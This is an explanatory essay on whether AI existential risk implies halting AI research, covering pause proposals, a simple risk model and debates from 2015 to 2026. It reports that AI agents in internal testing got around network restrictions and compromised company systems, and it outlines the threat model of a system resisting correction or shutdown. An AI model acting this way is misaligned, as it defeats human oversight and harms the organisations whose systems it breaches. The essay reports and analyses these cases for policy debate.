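# Does calling AI an existential risk mean that AI research should be stopped?

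## What is being warned about, and what could be restricted

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction, or leave humanity alive but with its future permanently and drastically reduced. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect thinking machines to take control. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", but he proposed no policy in response. By November 2026, people who started from roughly the same warning were making many policy proposals. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, were calling for limits on their own technology, two members of Congress had a bill to ban the most advanced kind of AI, and protesters were marching through London for a pause.

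### The warning

In his 2002 essay *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or severely and permanently reduce its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he sorted existential catastrophes into four classes: humanity dies out early, survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches maturity in a form flawed beyond repair, or reaches it in good order and later ruins its prospects. The word "early" matters because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will go extinct at some point whatever anyone does, if only with the heat death of the universe, so extinction as such cannot be the catastrophe.

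One class of existential catastrophe is that humanity survives but stagnates. Bostrom mentions that this could happen under a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, among other routes. On this definition, a ban on AI that nobody could ever lift might itself count as an existential catastrophe if it kept civilisation from maturing.

A risk also has a probability, which Bostrom understands as how confident a reasonable observer should be in the outcome, given today's evidence. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within ten years, but he called the risk from existing models low. His warning, like most of this kind, is about systems that nobody has built yet.

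The usual account of how the catastrophe would happen begins with training. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding what they can measure, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and what they can measure is never quite what they want. In a weak system, this mismatch causes mistakes that people notice and fix. A system more capable than its makers could pursue the badly specified goal in ways they had not foreseen, and it would have a reason to stop them from correcting it, because it could not reach the goal once switched off. If it succeeded, they would not get a second attempt. Researchers call the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend "alignment", and they do not yet know how to do it for systems far more capable than people. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and well-known sceptic, disputes the claim that a system would resist being switched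 off, because he sees no reason for a machine to try to preserve itself unless someone programs it to.

People could also do the damage on purpose, using a system that obeys them, for instance to help build a biological weapon.

### What goes by the name of AI research

"Stop AI research" could refer to at least six activities, and they do not all feed the danger in the same way.

Restrictions could apply at several stages between an idea and a product. First, somebody publishes an idea, as Google researchers did in 2017 with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. After that, nobody can take it back. Others do capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, or safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). The two kinds of research overlap,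 since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. A company then trains a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time, which takes a great deal of compute (chips, data centres and electricity). Its staff use the new model internally before the company releases it to the public.

Serious trouble has already occurred before release, the stage that looks like the natural place for a rule because outsiders see it. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that in July 2026, during internal testing at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule requiring tests before release would not have prevented this, because it happened during testing.

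Internal use of AI models also contributes to capability research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. The end point of this trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors.

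Companies can restrict these activities one at a time, and one of them has. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said that it would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It also said that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for capability research, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Neither limit applies to safety research or the models already on sale. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* first describes Anthropic as delaying a model's "release" and later as delaying its "pretraining". Delaying training will probably delay release too, but a law against releasing a model would still let the company train it and use it in-house.

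Lawmakers can also restrict the compute needed for training. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Such a law could make training harder without regulating who may study what.

### Steering, slowing, pausing, halting

Stopping or pausing AI development is different from slowing it down. In one passage of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", and then says that developers must "not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down".

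Steering means changing what people build, in what order and with what safeguards, without aiming to change the overall speed. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a textbook on AI, proposed this kind of change in 2014. According to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a notice from CSER, the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, he wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values. Alignment would then be an intrinsic part of AI research, as containment is of nuclear fusion research. He thought regulating basic research would be misguided.

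Slowing, or pacing, means letting capabilities advance, but later than they otherwise would. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly defines pacing the frontier as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level arrive in a given jurisdiction.

A pause temporarily stops a named activity, such as training models above a given size. A halt has no fixed length and ends only once stated conditions are met.

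By these definitions, many calls for a pause are really calls for a halt. The group behind the London march is called Pause AI UK, but one marcher wanted a moratorium on training larger systems until people could do it safely, which could take two years or forever. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would "pause" advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. Sanders and Casar plainly expect that to happen, but they set no date for it.

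Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as a whole, but he has paused a training run at his own company and wants the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily for safety reasons. Who has to stop also matters a great deal, because his main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never says whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. The complaint is fair, because someone who thinks a universal stop would be good but unattainable disagrees with Amodei about much less than someone who thinks it would be bad.

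### The range of responses

Here are the main responses to the warning, ordered by how much they forbid, with an example of each.

1. Fund safety research. Anthropic moved more than 100 of its staff to safety work in late 2026, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. This spends salaries and not grants, but the effect is the same in kind: more people work on making AI less dangerous.
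2. Require tests before release. Amodei has proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organisations that they license. The United States already had a weaker arrangement. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may share frontier models with the government before release, if they choose to.
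3. Slow capability gains. Amodei has also suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).
4. Pause large training runs. In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed an open letter that asked AI labs to pause such training for at least six months.
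5. Halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit published in October 2025, want a prohibition that stays until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it.
6. Forbid some research outright. Casar says that his bill would immediately halt certain capabilities, among them "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans"; the quotation comes from the sponsors' press release, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A draft international treaty would go further and put kinds of research themselves off limits.

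This order is rough because it ranks measures by what they prohibit, and a measure that prohibits little can still cause long delays. Three successive models with a 90-day wait each add up to 270 days of waiting, about one and a half times as long as a six-month pause. This comparison somewhat understates how restrictive the pause is, since a company could continue capability research with its older models during the waits.

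Only the outright prohibition forbids research itself. Safety funding adds research. A testing requirement applies to a finished model, and a waiting period limits what a company may do with that model for a few months. A pause on large training runs still lets people publish, run small experiments and study existing models. Russell therefore did not contradict himself when he signed the 2023 letter, nine years after arguing against regulating basic research.

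Halting work towards superintelligence is the hard case, and how much research it would stop depends on the definition. The Future of Life Institute means systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The summary of the Sanders–Casar bill sets a much lower bar, covering any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A model as good as an ordinary professional at most office work might meet the bill's test while falling far short of the Institute's. A ban using the bill's definition would therefore cover a lot of what companies now regard as ordinary capability research, while one using the Institute's would let most AI research continue, except work whose purpose is to build such a system.

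### Slowing as a kind of mitigation

Mitigation is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of a catastrophe. Slowing AI down is one candidate, although people often present slowing and mitigation as alternatives. Anthropic said it put off pretraining to gain time to improve the model's security and alignment, so the delay was meant to be a form of mitigation, or at least to allow time for it.

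Measures to make AI safer can also slow its development. Tests take time, and a company that moves people from capability research to safety research will probably advance more slowly, whether or not it meant to. But some delays don't reduce the risk. If everyone stops for six months, does nothing useful with the time and then carries on as before, the same dangerous system may arrive six months later. Advocates of a delay therefore have to show in each case that it would lower the risk.

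People tend to treat the two remaining questions as one. The first is whether the warning implies a halt. Sanders said "AI is an existential threat to humanity. It must be treated as such", and went straight on to the permanent ban in his bill. The second is whether reducing the risk requires any slowdown, rather than only steering the research. Someone can answer no to the first and yes to the second, as Amodei does. Russell in 2014 saw a serious danger and proposed only steering.

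## The inference from "it could kill us" to "stop the research"

"AI could kill everyone, so we should stop AI research" has a gap in the middle. The premise is about what might happen, and the conclusion is about what to do. A surgeon who warns that an operation could kill the patient has not yet said whether to operate, because that also depends on the other treatments available and on what happens to the patient without any. The argument about AI needs at least three more premises:

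1. Other measures cannot reduce the risk enough.
2. A halt would hold, rather than just move the work to other companies or countries.
3. What people lose by halting is worth less than the risk that the halt removes.

Many people who reject the conclusion deny only one of these premises, but Amodei denies all three. He opposes stopping the research because he believes that people can build AI safely, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that it has great benefits.

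### Who accepts which premise

Campaigners for a halt think milder measures would leave too much of the danger in place. Amadori, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that people will survive superintelligence only if the world restricts the development of powerful AI as well as its deployment. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* responds to an essay claiming that even someone who cares only about catastrophe should oppose a pause. It argues that people propose pauses because they have already judged milder proposals inadequate.

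In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the most common reason for extreme pessimism, which is that alignment means hitting a very precise target on the first try, and AI systems asked to do the alignment research would miss key parts of the problem. He associates this view with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligence. Mowshowitz finds it reasonable but is not fully convinced.

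Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, thinks ordinary engineering practice is enough. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a recorded conversation, he points out that car makers design for speed but also put in brakes and a steering wheel. Similarly, he expects AI developers to test a system before they give it control over anything.

Whether a halt would hold depends more on politics than on AI. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), a pause "just does not work", and one that did work would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. The hard part, on this account, is getting rival states to commit to a common institution. Anthropic has used a similar premise to justify its own work. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company calls that work a "calculated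 bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. This justification would no longer apply if a halt could hold, because powerful AI would then not be inevitable.

Some people agree with the campaigners about the danger and about what would be worth giving up to avoid it, and reject only the premise that the research can be stopped. Leahy and Gabe, who have discussed moratoriums with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians, complain that too many of them think a stop would be great but infeasible, and so advocate something weaker.

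The effect of a pause also depends on who takes part. Fudan University summarises a report in which Anthropic said that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less, since its competitors would carry on, and that a useful pause would have to be verifiable and cover leading laboratories in several countries. The two governments that matter most were not keen on a slowdown in September 2026. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Donald Trump rejected one and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal for one a "Cold War playbook".

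In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks the stakes of overregulating AI are minuscule compared with those of underregulating it. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, and compares people who worry that it would to someone on fire who does not want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. Pinker takes the harms of a halt much more seriously. He thinks exaggerated fear of nuclear power kept countries burning fossil fuels, which kill far more people than reactor accidents do, and that fear of genetically modified crops deprived people of better nutrition.

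One argument for stopping does not depend on whether a halt would hold. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, pictures a car driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Amodei proposes to drive more slowly, but Häggström says Amodei has to stop the car. Häggström's moral principle is that if you are on track to destroy the world, you should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid it. The analogy leaves out other cars, but he means the principle to apply whatever they do. Someone who accepts this as a duty does not need to know whether competitors will stop too. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives does need to know, and the rest of the argument depends on the probabilities.

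### The same warning, opposite policies

Let p be the chance of an existential catastrophe if AI work continues without mitigation, and let r be the share of that risk that mitigation would remove. The risk with mitigation is then p(1 − r).

Now suppose that the careful developers try to halt instead, and that the halt has a chance s of holding. If it holds, assume that there is no catastrophe from AI. If it fails, others build the technology, with a risk of q. The risk after an attempted halt is therefore (1 − s)q. If the catastrophe is so bad that nothing else matters by comparison, halting is better only when

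(1 − s)q < p(1 − r).

The table shows the result for two values of r and two of s, with p = 10% and q = 15%. These numbers are invented, and q is higher than p on the assumption that anyone who ignores a halt is also likely to be less careful.

| Share of risk that mitigation removes (r) | Chance that a halt holds (s) | Risk with careful development | Risk with an attempted halt | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
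| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2% | 7.5% | Proceed |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 2% | 0.75% | Halt |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 8% | 7.5% | Halt |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 8% | 0.75% | Halt |

Everyone in this table accepts the same warning of a 10% risk. Those who think mitigation works well should proceed if a halt has a 50% chance of holding and should try to halt if it has a 95% chance, with the switch at about 87%. Those who think mitigation removes only a fifth of the risk should try to halt even at 50%.

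Becoming more frightened of AI does not by itself change which option is safer. If p and q both double, both sides of the inequality double too, so the safer option stays the same. Someone who moves from a 10% to a 20% chance of doom has a reason to care more about the choice, but no new reason to prefer a halt, unless whatever alarmed them also made them think that mitigation works less well or that a halt would be easier to enforce. So it is a mistake to infer which policy a person favors from their probability of doom.

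If the people who carry on after a failed halt are as careful as the people who stopped, then q is 2%, the same as the risk from careful development, and trying to halt lowers the risk however small its chance of holding. The case against an uncertain halt therefore depends on the people who carry on being less careful. Each company in a race can believe this about its competitors, but they cannot all be right. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to this way of thinking. He says that whether people put it in crudely nationalist terms or in careful and regretful ones, the plan is the same: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He would rather people act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that.

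Buterin, a programmer best known for the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was replying to Scott Alexander, a blogger who shares much of his worry. "SURA" stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the advice that AI companies and their employees should stop work at once, whatever others do, and tell the world why. Alexander opposes SURA even though he puts the chance of doom at 25%, according to Zvi's account of the debate. He thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. In his fallback plan, the most safety-minded companies build up a lead, pause among themselves shortly before AI becomes really dangerous, and use the time to work on alignment. He thinks a very good version of this plan has a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

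Alexander thinks r is high and Habryka thinks it is low. They disagree much less about whether a halt by everyone would be good. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander telling his critics that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

A company can also stop research as an experiment. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and start again if nobody follows. If nobody does, the careful company rejoins the race, and the risk returns to something like 2%, rather than the 15% expected if it stayed out. If there is an even chance that others join, and the risk is zero when they do, the overall risk is 1%, half of what it would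 be without the attempt. This assumes that the company loses nothing important by waiting. If falling behind raised the risk after a failed attempt to more than 4%, not trying would have been safer. Irving also warns that a conditional pause may be harder to carry out than a simple one, because the company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing.

All of these quantities can change. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) treats alignment and slowing AI down as two ways to spend the same money and effort. Alignment work raises r, and successful campaigning and diplomacy raise s. Herd and cousin_it started on different sides and persuaded each other on many points.

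### How bad the loss has to be

So far the catastrophe has been so bad that the benefits of AI could be ignored. For a smaller loss they have to come back in. Let L be the badness of the catastrophe and B the value of what people give up if a halt holds. (If it fails, others build the AI and most of the benefits arrive anyway.) Halting is then worth it only if

[p(1 − r) − (1 − s)q] × L > s × B.

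With r = 0.8 and s = 0.95, the halt lowers the risk from 2% to 0.75%, a reduction of 1.25 percentage points. Dividing 0.95 by 0.0125 gives 76, so for the halt to be justified, the catastrophe must be more than 76 times as bad as losing the benefits. Most people would say that human extinction is more than 76 times as bad as getting new medicines ten years late. But on these numbers it would be wrong to halt research to prevent a cyberattack that did ten times as much damage as the delay.

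The comparison also depends on how long the halt lasts. A ban that nobody could ever lift might itself be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, and B would then be nearly as large as L. Grace could not call the losses from too much regulation minuscule without her claim that a stop would not last.

Pinker objects to the other extreme, treating the loss as practically infinite. He says that any logically possible scenario could then justify any amount of spending, including a plan to prevent the evolution of killer gerbils. Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding killer gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether this was a good idea. His reply answers the gerbil example, but Pinker is right that a vast loss is no substitute for evidence about its probability. An enormous L also doesn't favour halting in particular. It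 makes the remaining risk the only thing that matters, so the choice depends on the comparison in the table above, which sometimes favours going ahead.

### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

Critics accused people who warned about AI of forgetting its benefits long before companies were discussing pauses. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, did so in a 2016 *MIT Technology Review* article headed "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He wrote that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often fail to consider how AI could prevent medical errors and reduce car accidents.

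Etzioni's main evidence was a survey of AI researchers about when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 people who answered, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable future and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

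The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had never asked his respondents about danger. Bostrom had, in a survey of the most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or worse. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and he was still worried. A distant catastrophe can still be worth preventing, as with climate change.

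They called the charge about benefits "nonsense". They compared it to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity, and then concluding that nobody should mention meltdowns or try to prevent them. Russell made the same point in his 2020 conversation with Pinker, saying that an engineer who worries about a design flaw is not "against electricity".

In his response, dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and he said that scientists should assess the risk from data. On everything else, he wrote that "time will tell". He did not address the analogy or defend what he had said about benefits.

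Etzioni had a better argument, which was that the danger was not urgent. Inverse reports that he called the worry reasonable on a timescale of 50 or 100 years. *New article from Oren Etzioni* reports that he listed warning signs in a later article, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. This is a claim about when to act, and it leaves open what people should do once the signs appear.

### How far the reactor analogy goes

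The analogy Dafoe and Russell used shows that someone can warn about a technology without opposing it. They ended by inviting readers to support work on the problem and did not ask anyone to stop the research.

The analogy is much weaker as an argument that research should continue. Engineers who worried about meltdowns knew how a reactor runs safely. They understood the chain reaction, could measure it, and could slow it with control rods, so they were looking for ways a working design might fail. Nobody has a design for a superintelligence that is known to be aligned, so AI researchers cannot simply look for flaws in one.

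When Pinker suggested that developers could test a system before using it, Russell replied that Intel had tested its Pentium chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a fault that made some results wrong. He argued that testing a superintelligence properly would require simulating the world and all the ways the system might use it. On describing what people want accurately enough for a machine to pursue it safely, he said, "We literally do not have a clue how to do that." Much more recently, Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* reports that the computer scientist Boaz Barak expects people to lose control of AI on the current path, but thinks that monitoring, together with a limit on the rate of progress, could prevent it.

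Humanity can also survive reactor accidents. After Chernobyl, engineers elsewhere could study what had gone wrong, but nobody gets a second attempt after an existential catastrophe.

Amodei has also compared AI with a reactor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he proposes a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successor. He likens this wait to a control rod, because it would stop the loop of models building models from speeding out of control. The comparison fits the speed of the process well, but an engineer can read from instruments whether a control rod has worked. At the end of the waiting period, somebody still has to judge whether the new model is safe, and the wait helps only if it gives people time to find out.

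In 2020, Russell thought catastrophe was unlikely, partly because people would probably get some early warnings and then put "very strong restrictions" on further development if they couldn't work out how to prevent it. Zvi, in *AI #197*, thinks people have already reached the point where they should stop. He sees no reason to think anyone could align a superintelligence, and no good plan for what to do with an aligned one, so he considers it "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one.

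### Arguing backwards from the policy

Someone could also reason in reverse that AI research must not stop, so the risk cannot be real. This is an argument from consequences, which rejects a claim because accepting it would have unwelcome consequences. Whether a superintelligence would escape control depends on how it works and what people do about it. The number of lives that AI could save in hospitals doesn't affect that, but it matters a great deal in deciding whether the risk is worth taking.

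Even someone who is quite certain that research should continue cannot conclude from this that the warning is false. The warning implies a halt only when combined with the three further premises, so if research should continue, at least one of the four claims is false, but it need not be the warning. Amodei accepts the warning and rejects the other three. If someone is certain because they think the benefits of research exceed its dangers, they have already assumed that the dangers are small, and cannot use their certainty as evidence that they are.

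Pinker avoids this mistake because he gives separate reasons for doubting the danger, such as that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He then adds that needless fear does harm. Russell's expectation that people would impose restrictions in time is also legitimate, because restrictions would lower the risk. But it commits him to saying that research should stop if the warnings come.

People at AI companies may believe their own warnings and still keep building because they think the work would continue without them. They can hold that reason sincerely, even if it is a bad one for building dangerous technology. So it is also a mistake to treat their continued work as proof that they don't believe the warnings.

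### Is the risk a fixed roll of the dice?

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that people sometimes imagined building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks this is fundamentally wrong because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Safeguards and testing affect whether criminals can use a model to build a biological weapon. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He says people can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices.

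Zvi replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He grants that careless developers can make things worse and that, in practice, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks Amodei has to believe that good management and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while setting an example on safety. Anthropic's need for the claim to be true is a reason to ask for the argument, though it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

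There are two claims here. The first is that people's choices affect the risk, so r is greater than zero. Amodei's examples support this, and hardly anyone in the dispute denies it. Campaigners for a halt believe it too, since halting is also a choice. The second is that good choices can make the risk very small, which means that r is close to one. Examples of how carelessness makes AI more dangerous show that the risk can rise from its current level, but they don't establish how far it can fall for systems more capable than the people who build them.

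How close r must be to one depends on the alternative. With the figures used earlier, if a halt has only an even chance of holding, careful development is safer as long as mitigation removes more than a quarter of the risk. If a halt is 95% likely to hold, mitigation has to remove more than 92.5%. Amodei therefore needs only modest optimism about safety to argue against a stop by Anthropic or the United States alone. To argue against a verified worldwide halt, he would need to be very optimistic about safety or rely on the benefits of AI.

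Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. As written, the promise does not depend on what competitors do. This brings him close to Häggström, who wants anyone on track to destroy the world to stop unconditionally, but they disagree about whether Anthropic is on such a track. Zvi sees no explanation of why the company would recognise that it could not build AI safely, and then stop.

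## What the warnings asked for and how they were read

People who warned that AI is an existential risk usually also said what they wanted done about it. Since 2015, some of them have complained that critics take them for enemies of AI research. They were right about the 2015 letters, but by 2023 many of the same people did want some of the work to stop, which made the complaint harder to defend.

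### The letters of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". Its signatories, who included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and the founders of the AI company DeepMind, called for more research. They wrote that AI might help to end disease and poverty, so "it is important to research how to reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". An accompanying twelve-page document proposed research on how to check that a system does what its designers specified, how to check that they specified the right thing, how to keep attackers out, and how to correct a system that turns out wrong. It ended with the worry that people might one day lose control of superintelligent machines, and proposed research to address that too.

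Neither document included a call to slow down. Oren Etzioni signed the letter the year before he accused people who warn about AI of forgetting its benefits. The BBC nonetheless headlined its report "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", nearly the opposite of what the experts had pledged.

In the summer of 2015, thousands of AI researchers signed another letter, this time asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Such weapons select and attack targets without a person making the decision. The proposed ban covered only this use of AI.

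### The Luddite Award

On 21 December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award. The award, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, goes to what ITIF regards as the year's worst anti-technology idea. The nominees included "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", the campaign against "killer robots", states that had restricted automatic licence plate readers, and a paper industry that opposed electronic labels. The public voted for a month, and the AI alarmists won with 27% of the vote.

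Three days after the nominations, Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied to the accompanying report, which had called the people behind the open letters "AI detractors" and their worries "Luddite-induced paranoia". Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute. Russell and Tegmark pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the letters. They added that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founder of control theory, had also thought that superhuman machines could be a problem for humanity, and that if these two were Luddites, the word had lost its meaning. They wrote that the goal was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation" by making sure that AI stays beneficial. Musk had just put $10 million into such research, and the Leverhulme Foundation had followed with $15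 million.

They also answered the charge by arguing that safety research protects AI research in general. If nobody works out how to keep AI under control, they said, some local failure like the stock market's "Flash Crash" may frighten the public and slow the whole field.

ITIF had argued against the weapons ban on the grounds that trying to stop an arms race would damage both the field of AI and national security. Russell and Tegmark answered that biologists and chemists had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and that both fields went on to flourish. The comparison works well for autonomous weapons, because most AI researchers can do their work without building them. It would work less well for a ban on superintelligence, which several of the largest companies are trying to build.

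When ITIF announced the winner in January 2016, its president, Robert Atkinson, was milder than the report had been. He said that Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites, and that hardly anyone had invested as much in AI research as Musk. But he complained that talk of doomsday "spooks policymakers and the public" and so would probably erode support for research, development and adoption.

The part of this prediction about money failed. Russell and Tegmark had already noted that AI attracted more investment than ever during the two years in which the debate intensified. They included the billion dollars behind the newly founded OpenAI, a large share of it from Musk. In March 2024, after two more public warnings, the Future of Life Institute complained of "vast investments in infrastructure to train ever-more giant AI systems". Atkinson could still say that investment would have grown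 even faster without the warnings, since nobody can observe what would have happened. But OpenAI's founders presented their company as a response to the danger, so at least one very large sum went into AI partly because people were worried about it.

Atkinson was more accurate about the public and policymakers. By 2026, two members of Congress were proposing a moratorium on AI data centres, and most Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good. It is unclear how much of this the scientists caused, because many people are mainly worried about their jobs.

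### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out on 22 March, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, and gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Institute staff drafted the letter in consultation with Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to it quickly.

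The letter said that its request "does not mean a pause on AI development in general". It asked researchers to work instead on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret, and to use the six months to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit. The institute repeated the point nine days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), writing that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on the use of products already on sale. Only a handful of companies could train anything larger than GPT-4, so only they would have had to stop. The institute answered the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by suggesting a threshold for the amount of computation used in a training run.

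Many descriptions were looser than this. Fortune (2023) reported a call for "a six-month moratorium on the development of advanced A.I. systems", which is correct about the length but slightly widens the scope. A headline in *The Guardian* described Musk as "demanding AI research pause". The host of a World Economic Forum podcast introduced Russell as someone who had called for "a halt in the development of advanced AI", but later correctly described the letter as a call for a six-month pause. In that interview Russell complained, "Some people say it bans AI research and so on." He said the signatories wanted time for regulation to catch up with a technology that was moving much faster than governments.

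Russell was right that the letter did not ask for a ban on AI research, but parts of it support the stronger reading. It says that people should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. This condition has no end date, and the institute admitted that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The letter's precedents for a pause are human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics. These include restrictions on research itself, and nobody expected the ban on human cloning to end after six months.

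The institute's FAQ cites a gentler precedent. In the 1970s scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared the hazards. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, they prohibited certain experiments, wrote rules for the others, and went back to work. The institute credits this with biotechnology's later progress. It is a good example of a pause that ended, though biologists in 1975 had a much clearer idea of what they needed to find out.

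Russell went further than the letter. When the interviewer asked whether companies should be trying to build artificial general intelligence at all, he said they should not unless they already had a way to keep control of it, and that going ahead without one was "completely irresponsible". He was asking for a conditional halt to one kind of project, which is much narrower than a ban on AI research. It still went well beyond his position in 2015, when he and Tegmark denied wanting to slow anything down, so their 2015 reply is an outdated source for what they wanted in 2023.

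Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did want a general halt, objected in *Time* that the letter did not go far enough, because solving alignment might take decades and only an indefinite stop would be enough. Other critics had different objections. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who works on the harms of existing AI systems, thought that the letter drew attention away from those harms and towards science fiction.

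### Regulating products or research

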